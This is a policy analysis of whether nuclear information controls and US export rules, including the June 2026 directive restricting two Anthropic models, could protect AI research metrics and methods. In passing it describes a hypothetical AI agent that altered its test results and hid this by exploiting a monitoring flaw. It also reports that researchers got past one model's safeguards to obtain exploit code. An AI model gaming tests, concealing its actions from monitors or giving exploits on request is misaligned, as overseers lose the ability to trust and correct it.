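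### How UCNI differs

UCNI rules protect only the government's information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022) defines the government's information as information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. This is very close to the ownership condition for classification. The rules can bind private companies and individuals who gain access to such information, but they don't cover a company's independent research.

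The information must also concern defense programs and cover one of three subjects: the design of nuclear production or utilization facilities, the security of those facilities and their materials, or nuclear weapon designs that used to be Restricted Data. The harm test resembles the one in section 147 but also covers the illegal production of a nuclear weapon. Under the U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021), the Secretary of Energy may consider how likely the harm would be if the information had never been available, which helps officials judge how much difference the information makes.

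Basic science, personal radiation exposure data and information about transporting low-level radioactive waste are exempt. Officials may not use the label to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also can't control a document that is already widely available to the public, but they can control one that isn't, even if it contains the same information.

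The Energy Department decides what counts as UCNI and records its decisions in written guidance. An employee who thinks a document may qualify sends it to a reviewing official, who has taken a course and passed a test. The official's appointment lasts at most three years, after which the official must take another test. This system is more centralized than the one for Safeguards Information, and it is practical because the department runs the weapons complex and can train its own staff and contractors.

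| | Safeguards Information | UCNI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | Anyone's, including a company's own documents | The government's |
| Main subject | Security at civilian nuclear companies | Design and security of defense facilities, and some former weapons secrets |
| Harm | Theft, diversion or sabotage | The same, or illegal production of a nuclear weapon |
| Who decides | An authorized person at the company or agency | A trained reviewer, using department guidance |
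| Usual access | Need to know, FBI check and background check | Need to know and an eligible role, such as federal employee or state official |
| Storage | Locked security container (a locked drawer for Modified Handling) | Locked drawer or cabinet, or a secured area |
| Civil penalty | Up to $100,000 per violation in the 1980 act | Up to $278,786 per violation in the 2022 rules |

UCNI is also exempt from FOIA under exemption 3, and courts can review the department's decisions. Officials must apply the minimum restrictions needed and may not use section 148 to keep information from the appropriate committees of Congress. Someone who isn't eligible for ordinary access can apply for specific information, and the department must respond within 30 days, either with a decision or by saying when it will decide. Willful violations can lead to criminal prosecution.

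Public reporting on the use of this power has shrunk. An older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quarterly report*, required the department to describe how it had applied each regulation or order, and to give the report to any interested person on request. Congress removed the statutory duty to report in 2013. The department's regulations still require a quarterly report, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Report concerning determinations* limits it to information that officials have identified as UCNI for the first time. Readers of the current report could learn that a new type of information was controlled, but not how often officials were using the older categories.

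### An outline for AI

Section 147 would be the natural starting point for an AI law, since most of the relevant information belongs to private companies. A fairly close adaptation might look like this:

1. The law binds companies that train AI models above a compute threshold, and anyone who acquires protected information from them.
2. It covers unpublished information that specifically identifies a company's detailed measures for protecting model weights and research computers, or for supervising AI agents. This includes weaknesses the company hasn't corrected.
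3. An agency must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to seriously harm public safety or national security. The harm must come from a significantly greater likelihood of theft of model weights, sabotage, or AI agents evading supervision.
4. The agency must apply the minimum restrictions needed and explain to Congress why narrower ones would not work.
5. Nobody may use the law to withhold basic research, the fact that a safety incident happened, or the harm it caused. Nor may anyone use it to avoid embarrassment, hide lawbreaking or restrain competition.
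6. Congress has access. So do state regulators and outside auditors, after a background check if they need one.
7. Protection ends when the company corrects the weakness, or after two years unless the agency justifies an extension.
8. The law cites FOIA exemption 3, provides for court review and requires a public report every year. Violators face fines, and willful violators face prosecution.

The ban on withholding information to avoid embarrassment comes from the UCNI rules. Like the clause on shipment routes, the protection for facts about safety incidents keeps basic facts public while letting officials withhold details that an attacker could use. The annual report would have no end date because the nuclear reporting duties have mostly lapsed. Congress stopped receiving quarterly reports on Safeguards Information the year before the commission began to expand the category.

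### What it would catch

Of the four entries in the example report, this law would most clearly cover part of entry D. If the AI agent hid its tampering by exploiting a flaw in the company's monitoring, the law would protect a detailed description of the flaw until the company fixed it. The company could still tell the public that an agent had altered its test results and that nobody noticed for nine days.

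Entry B, the figure that 60% of experiments run without human review, probably isn't covered by the law. An attacker could learn from it that there are gaps, but not where they are. A list of the experiments that nobody checks could be covered, because it would be a bit like a guard's patrol schedule.

Entry C is a research method rather than a security measure, so it doesn't qualify either. Congress could adapt section 148, which protects the design of some nuclear facilities, to cover AI training methods, but the harm test would be difficult to carry over. Section 148 can refer to the illegal production of nuclear weapons because domestic and international laws prohibit it. A company that learned the new method and trained a better model with it would not normally break any such law, so Congress would first have to decide which uses of the method it wanted to prevent.

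Entry A, the speedup of 2.5 times, is what an official worried about an AI race would most want to protect, but it fits the nuclear rules poorly. Those rules mostly protect information about how to carry out a theft, not about whether it would be worthwhile. The best argument for including the speedup concerns whether a theft would be worthwhile, since a foreign government might try harder to steal from a company that was ahead. Congress kept the quantities in certain shipments public, even though a thief might want to know them. The commission said in 2008 that the limits on how much radioactive material a company may hold are generally not Safeguards Information, though it might withhold them on other grounds.

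Congress could write a new harm test that included the risk of a foreign government accelerating its own AI program. Officials would then have to predict how that government would respond to a particular figure. They could rarely prove their case under the "likely to" standard that Hendrie opposed, but under "could reasonably be expected to" they could make a plausible case about almost any impressive result, including benchmark scores that companies publish to attract customers. The question from section 148 would help somewhat, because officials could ask how much difference the figure would make to a government that could already test the company's public models. A single speedup figure may often make little difference.

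### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The commission can enforce its rules partly because it already licenses the companies. It knows who they are, requires security plans from them and inspects their sites. The United States has no such system for AI. A compute threshold would identify some of the companies, but an agency would also need to know what documents they had and whether they were protecting them. It would probably need the power to require reports and inspect the companies, so the law would have to be much broader than a secrecy rule.

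Nuclear security also produces a fairly stable list of sensitive facts. Lock combinations and alarm layouts are easy to recognize, and employees can follow a guide on how to treat them. Companies are still working out how to measure AI research automation, and they can use the same label for different things. One developer might count an experiment as reviewed if a person reads the results, while another might require a person to check the code. A rule that protected "the share of experiments without human review" would cover both measurements, and a company could avoid it by tracking something slightly different.

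The consequences of a leak also differ. If someone publishes a plant's patrol schedule, the company can make it much less useful by changing the patrols. A leaked figure for how fast a developer's research was going last quarter stays informative until the pace of research changes enough to make it out of date, and neither the developer nor the agency can do much to make that happen sooner.

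## Whether export-control definitions of technology cover AI progress metrics

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting civilian and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. They bind private companies directly and can apply to information that a company created with its own money, so they avoid the main weakness of CUI markings. But the EAR restrict information that people need to make or run something, and nobody needs a speedup figure to do either. A secret training method fits the definitions much better, though no current entry on the control list seems to cover one.

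### What counts as technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines technology as information necessary for the "development," "production" or "use" of an item, or for related work such as installing or repairing it. An item can be a physical product, software or another piece of technology.

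Under BIS's definition, technology can take any form, including conversations, tables, formulae and what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. This breadth is useful for controlling progress metrics, which spread easily by word of mouth.

The three activities come from manufacturing but apply to AI fairly easily. Development covers every stage before serial production, including design research and design analyses, according to SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from a national laboratory at Stanford. Training a new model would presumably count as development, and running it as use. Almost everything in a frontier developer's research files relates to development somehow, so the word "necessary" is the main limit on what the definition covers.

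BIS doesn't define "necessary". The law-firm alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) points out that Congress used the same word in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the EAR. BIS would therefore have trouble extending the rules on its own authority to information that merely interests a foreign government.

### What "required" adds

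Whether a company needs a license to share information that meets the definition of technology usually depends on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of controlled items. The list controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of the items on it, under a provision reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*.

"Required" is narrower than "necessary" and covers only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Technologies A, B and C let a factory make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are required technology, even though the factory needs all five to reach 400 MHz.

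BIS uses a garage door opener to explain "peculiarly responsible" in a related definition. One control entry covers equipment for setting off explosives electrically. Someone could use a garage door opener's signal to trigger a bomb, but BIS doesn't treat the opener as designed for that purpose. A device with a longer range, advanced encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would qualify, because those properties have a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the controlled function.

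Technology that no list entry covers can still be subject to the EAR, under the label EAR99. Companies can send most EAR99 technology to most countries without a license, but they may need one for an embargoed country, a blacklisted organization or certain military uses. A lot of AI research is probably in this category, subject to the rules but not tightly controlled.

### The example report under these definitions

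Entry A, the speedup of 2.5 times, almost certainly isn't technology. A rival could build the same research tools without knowing the figure, and the figure alone wouldn't help it do so. A foreign government might spend more on AI after learning the figure, but that wouldn't make the figure information necessary for development.

A lawyer for the government could reply that development includes design research, and that managers use such figures to choose their tools. Suppose the report compared two systems of AI agents and found that one sped up research by 2.5 times and the other by 1.3 times. A competitor would learn which approach to pursue, but would still need to know how the better system worked. If an appendix listed the agents' instructions and software tools, and how the company divided computing power among the agents, the appendix could well be technology, but the headline figure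 still wouldn't be.

Entry B, the share of experiments that run without human review, falls outside the definition of technology for the same reason. A description of the automatic checks that replaced the human reviewers might meet the definition, since an engineer could use the description to build or operate a similar system.

The size of entry C's efficiency gain isn't technology either, but the method is information for developing a model. A company could object that the method isn't strictly necessary, because it could train the same model the old way with three times the compute. BIS would probably reject this argument, since it would also exempt nearly every improvement to a manufacturing process. The objection is stronger against the narrower word "required", though how strong depends on what the control entry measures.

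Entry D's bare facts about the tampering aren't technology, but a full account of how the agent avoided detection might be. The Commerce Control List has an entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software", which is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. The account might fall under that entry if it would help someone write such software. BIS's controls on intrusion software allow for "vulnerability disclosure", in which people report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analyze it with them, so the developer could discuss the flaw with the maker of its monitoring software.

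### Control entries for AI

Even information that clearly counts as technology, such as entry C's method, must match an entry on the control list before BIS can control it as a listed item. The only entry the United States has written specifically for frontier AI models covered their weights.

BIS created the entry, numbered 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS said the entry applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry did not cover models with publicly available weights or closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the threshold.

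According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies could not export controlled weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and in most other countries only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could store them, in data centers that met strict security standards. If a cloud company was helping a customer from outside the allied group train a model with controlled weights, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* directed the company to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and then to apply for a license or warn the customer to do so.

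Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the restrictions, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge of BIS told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The announcement could not by itself repeal the regulation. After the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, issued a decision on the announcement in May 2026, the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the rule "remains codified and legally in effect" and that they should keep checking their transactions against it.

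That ended on November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule. This also removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new regulation restricts chips and access to large amounts of computing power, which are inputs to AI research, but it doesn't restore a control on model weights.

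Restoring 4E091 wouldn't protect entry C's method, because 4E091 controlled model weights and not the techniques for producing them. Borrowing its threshold wouldn't help much either. Suppose a model would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, well above the limit, but the new method cuts that to a third, or 0.8 × 10^26. The resulting model is just as capable but falls below the limit, so its weights would be free to export. The method is not "peculiarly responsible" for exceeding the threshold, since it keeps models under it.

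An entry based on capability would work better. If BIS controlled models that reached a certain score on an AI research test, a method needed to reach that score would resemble technologies D and E in the 400 MHz example. But a richer developer might reach the same score with the old method and more chips, so lawyers could dispute whether the new method was "required". BIS could avoid that dispute by listing the technology it wanted to control, such as unpublished methods that cut training compute by more than half.

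Existing entries for advanced chips aren't a good substitute. The method may run on controlled chips and make better use of them, but it isn't responsible for the performance that puts the chips on the list.

BIS can also act faster by using 0Y521, a temporary category added to the control list in 2012 for items that no existing entry covers. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. An entry normally lapses after a year unless BIS renews it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it again for frontier models once officials identify the technical characteristics that concern them.

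A 0E521 entry could cover entry C's method fairly quickly, but BIS would have to describe the technology publicly, and competitors might learn where to look from a precise description. It wouldn't cover entry A, because anything BIS adds as technology must still meet the definition of technology.

### Whether a model's output can be technology

AI systems produce a growing share of the information in a developer's research files, and export lawyers disagree about whether export controls cover that information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that they do. Neither the EAR nor the State Department's parallel rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), depends on who or what created the information. A usable missile guidance design is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it.

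The Law Reform Institute tested whether this could happen. Working with an ITAR expert, it asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of weapons technology, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test didn't establish that they were accurate.

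Much of what a chatbot produces is already public, and the EAR exempt published information. But according to Just Security, the exemption won't always cover a chatbot's output, because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and an answer to one user isn't a publication, even if the model is open to everyone.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, applies the same reasoning to computer attacks, arguing that instructions from a model could be "information necessary" for developing controlled hacking tools. He was writing after the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which restricted foreigners' access to two whole models. The theory is harder to apply to that kind of access because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, answers that a model hasn't yet given are only potential technology, and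 BIS has said that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

Another question is who would be responsible. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cites a 2009 BIS opinion that a company renting out computing power isn't the exporter of what its customers create and send abroad. Just Security would treat an AI company as the exporter because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. The cloud comparison is imperfect because a cloud company only supplies the machines, while an AI company's model writes the technical content.

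The argument seems sound for an answer that a model has actually given. It changes little for progress metrics, because "research runs 2.5 times as fast" isn't technology, whether an AI agent or a human manager writes it in a weekly summary. It matters more for entry C. If an AI agent discovers the new training method and explains it to an employee, the explanation is as much technology as a human researcher's paper would be.

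### Published information

Information that meets every definition above is still outside the EAR once it is published. eCFR's *Published* defines this as making it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. SLAC's *Publicly Available* explains that posting it on an open website or distributing it freely at a conference is enough. In some cases, submitting a manuscript is also enough. The 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations included manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers among its examples, so a scientist didn't have to wait for the journal to publish the work.

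Export controls still cover a few kinds of published material. Some encryption software stays controlled after publication, a policy that Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged in court in the 1990s as a restriction on speech. The 2024 Code of Federal Regulations also controls computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even if they are on the internet. Both rules concern material that a computer or machine can use directly, so they would be a closer precedent for model weights than for a speedup figure.

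Under the general rule, a company can take information outside the EAR by publishing it. While entry C's method is secret, emailing it to a researcher in Beijing is an export, and could need a license if a list entry covered the method. If the developer posts the method on its website, the EAR no longer apply to it, even though the same researcher can read it there.

Exempting published information makes sense because a license requirement for information that anyone can download would achieve little and would burden ordinary research. The exemption probably won't lead many companies to publish valuable methods, since they have commercial reasons to keep them secret. The government has much less protection against someone with no commercial stake. The rule's opening words don't limit who can make the information public, so a method that an employee leaked online could apparently qualify too,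 even if the leak was illegal. CUI controls, by contrast, still apply to information after it leaks.

For model weights, the exemption can be permanent in practice as well as in law. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

### Fundamental research

A second exclusion covers results in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers intend to publish but haven't yet. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* limits this exclusion to fields where researchers ordinarily publish and share their results widely, and to work for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research that a journal rejects can still qualify, because BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treats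 research as fundamental if the researchers intend to publish it.

A university group that discovered entry C's method and planned to publish it could therefore discuss it freely with foreign colleagues. The frontier developer could not rely on the exclusion, because results that a company decides to keep proprietary become subject to the EAR if they otherwise fall within its scope. Whether the rules cover a method can thus depend on what its inventors plan to do with it. If the developer later lifted all its restrictions on publication, the results could qualify for the exclusion again.

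Research can go through some kinds of review before publication and still qualify for the exclusion. A sponsor can check that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal the sponsor's secrets, and a university can briefly delay publication to protect patent rights. Researchers can also voluntarily submit work to the US government for review, as long as they release it in line with the outcome. But if a company lends a secret method to a university, using it for fundamental research doesn't by itself remove any export controls on the method.

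### Directive 189

The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* describes the EAR's concept of fundamental research as consistent with National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. Officials were worried that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from open American science. Reagan decided that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required controlling federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government would do so by classifying it.

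The directive rejected intermediate controls, at least for open science. Under it, an agency that funds a university study of how much AI tools speed up research should either classify the results, if they meet the ordinary conditions for classification, or let the researchers publish them. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the policy remained in effect.

The directive does not rule out export controls, because it allows restrictions that Congress has provided for in statutes, and export control rests on a statute. It also separates fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, so it does not protect the example report. The case for an all-or-nothing rule is also weaker for companies than for universities. University scientists lose a lot when vague restrictions stop them from talking to colleagues, while a frontier developer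 has usually decided to keep its methods secret before any official gets involved.

### Ron Fouchier's export license

The Netherlands took a different approach to openly published science. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. He submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. A US government advisory board at first recommended leaving out key details, but in March 2012 it supported publishing a revised version.

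The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send the paper abroad. European Union rules controlled H5N1 and the technology for producing it, which in the government's view included the paper's methods. Fouchier applied under protest and received the license in April 2012. *Science* published the paper that June.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. The European rules had exemptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain, but in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled that neither applied. It found that the work had a practical goal, making the virus transmissible through the air, and that Fouchier had gone beyond published methods in choosing and combining his steps. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside because the center had received its license and so had no legal interest in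 the dispute. The appeals court did not decide whether Fouchier had needed a license.

The case shows that an export authority can require permission before a scientific paper is published, and that an exemption for published information doesn't protect the paper at that stage unless it also covers work intended for publication. Fouchier would have had a much better argument under the American exclusion, since he meant to publish his results in a journal. The European exemption depended more on the purpose of the work. BIS defines "basic scientific research" similarly, excluding work directed mainly at a specific practical aim, but the American exclusion for fundamental research doesn't use that test.

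Most AI research would probably not meet it. People usually develop a training method to train better models, so a country that put training methods on its control list and followed the Haarlem court could require a license for an academic paper about one. A paper that reported only how much faster research had become would be less likely to need a license, because the requirement would apply only if the paper contained technology as the controls define it.

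## Deemed exports and the June 2026 directive to Anthropic

US law treats explaining controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the two people are colleagues in the same office. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this rule, along with ordinary export controls, to restrict access to two of Anthropic's AI models, and Anthropic shut both off worldwide. A similar restriction on research information could badly disrupt a frontier developer, because many of its researchers probably come from abroad. It also would not stop US citizens from sharing the information with one another.

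### How the rule works for one employee

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. "Release" includes oral and written exchanges under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, and also letting a foreign person look at something that reveals the technology, so a researcher could make a deemed export by sketching a method on a whiteboard.

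Suppose a frontier developer wants to put a new researcher on a project that uses controlled technology. Drawing on the rule and on Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company checks whether she is a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and "protected individuals", a legal category that includes refugees and people with asylum.
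2. If she isn't exempt, the company works out which country the export would go to. The rule uses her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
3. The company looks up the technology on the Commerce Control List to see whether it needs a license for that country.
4. If it does, the company looks for an exception. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries.
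5. If no exception applies, the company applies for a license for her alone and includes her resume. Officials assess the risk of diversion, meaning that the technology might end up with someone who shouldn't have it.
6. The company keeps her away from the controlled work until officials decide. They may attach conditions to an approval, such as particular security measures.

The wait for a license can be a serious problem in a field that moves as fast as AI. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS took longer on average to process license applications during most of the first year and a half of the second Trump administration, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

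A license for one researcher doesn't cover her colleagues. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains that if she describes the technology to a coworker of a different foreign nationality, she makes a "deemed reexport", which may need its own authorization. Green card holders are exempt, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can see everything without a license, while a British colleague on a work visa may need one.

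### The directive and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

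After the government learned of Amazon's findings, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, the company would need a license to export either model or to give any foreign national access, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

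Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the concern. When the company tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Although Anthropic ran the tests itself and its own product was at issue, the results raise a fair question about why the government singled out these two models.

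On June 26, Lutnick partly reversed the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

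Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. That data might let Anthropic comply with a future order by cutting off only foreign users.

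### The legal grounds and the objections

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company in private that it needs a license for something. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

- The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
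- Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of diversion some factual basis. They were more doubtful about the order's reach, because Section 744.22 covers a specific group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied equally to Canadians and Germans. The firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

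It is also doubtful that using a model counts as receiving an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

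Commerce could reply that people can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the results. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. This is a good legal argument, but it would be less reassuring as policy if distilling a model proved much easier than reverse engineering a program.

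The objection is weaker for Anthropic researchers who work directly with model weights. They probably do receive technology, so Commerce had a better claim to restrict their access than a customer's.

The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would give BIS clear authority to control remote access to items already subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown's lawyers take it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is only modest evidence that BIS lacked it, since one chamber can't settle what an existing law means and legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt. In August the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

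Four members of the House, two from each party, raised a procedural objection in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before the order.

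In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, so a license for a single engineer could get more interagency scrutiny than an order that cut off a product Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

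### How the lawsuit ended

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate statute on economic sanctions protects from some government restrictions.

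Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic negotiated over the directive instead of suing. That was probably the faster way to restore access to its models, but it left Commerce's legal theory untested, and Commerce could still use it against another company.

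Kessler seemed to regard that as useful. Under the June executive order, developers can choose whether to show the government new models before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer skipped this step, and that companies now knew this.

### How many researchers a rule could affect

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. China is the largest foreign source. MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had been undergraduates in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

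These figures overstate how many people the deemed-export rule would cover. The 70% includes naturalized citizens, green card holders and Americans who studied abroad, all of whom are exempt. Frontier developers don't publish how many of their researchers are foreign persons under the EAR.

Even a much lower share would disrupt ordinary work. Suppose half of the 70%, or 35% of a company's researchers, were foreign persons. In a meeting of six researchers chosen at random, the chance that none was a foreign person would be 0.65 to the sixth power, or about 8%. The company would have to get licenses, reorganize its teams by nationality or leave the controlled subject out of most meetings.

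Some foreign researchers would presumably leave or never come. China actively recruits AI researchers, including foreigners with no ties to the country. Before the June directive, US officials had considered barring foreign employees at American developers from the most advanced models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of the executive order. A rule that drove researchers to Chinese companies could give China much more than a leaked speedup figure would, because they would bring their skills and what they remember of the work.

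### Technology control plans and graded vetting

Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades. They manage compliance with technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may access controlled information and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

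Just Security proposes that frontier developers do the same, with some changes. An ordinary company can log who opened a controlled file, but an AI model can generate controlled information that was never in any file, so a developer would need to log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs. The amount of vetting would depend on what an employee could access.

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
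|---|---|
| Ordinary work, as for most staff | A check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking abilities | A review of contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties |
| Ability to move model weights or disable safeguards | Questions like those for a security clearance, including finances and foreign influence, with continuing checks |

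The middle level borrows from the State Department's weapons export rules, under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from receiving technical data. This approach is a better way to find a spy than excluding everyone from a particular country, and it lets most foreign employees keep working normally.

California law complicates the vetting. If a company hires an outside firm to investigate an employee, it must describe the inquiry to the employee, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Few counterintelligence investigators would want to show a suspect their conclusions. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter to Anthropic directed national security agencies to help AI companies secure their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". The government could run the sensitive checks itself and give the company only a recommendation about access.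 A drawback is that the employee might lose a job over evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen.

A company's own vetting doesn't replace a license where the rules require one. Chinese nationals have no exception comparable to those for nationals of partner countries, so a developer would have to apply for a separate license for each person. The weapons rules are stricter, with a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. Since a developer can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those rules, Just Security concludes that companies may have to keep some employees out of work meant to elicit weapons information. This work includes certain tests for chemical or biological risks, which are among the most important safety tests.

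### Discussing the example report at work

Under current law, the deemed-export rule would apply only to the technical details in the example report, mainly entry C's training method, and only if BIS put the method on the control list. The developer could then prepare two versions of the report. Exempt and licensed employees would get the method, and everyone else would read only that training now needs a third of the compute.

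Entry A would be much harder to handle. It isn't technology under the current definition, so a manager can tell any employee that research runs 2.5 times as fast. If Congress changed that definition and BIS then controlled progress metrics for every foreign country, stating the figure at a staff meeting would be a deemed export to the country of every non-exempt person in the room. An Indian researcher who repeated it to a Brazilian colleague over lunch would make a deemed reexport. Some of these employees would already have a good idea of the figure, because they could see how quickly their own projects were moving, and the company may have based it on their estimates.

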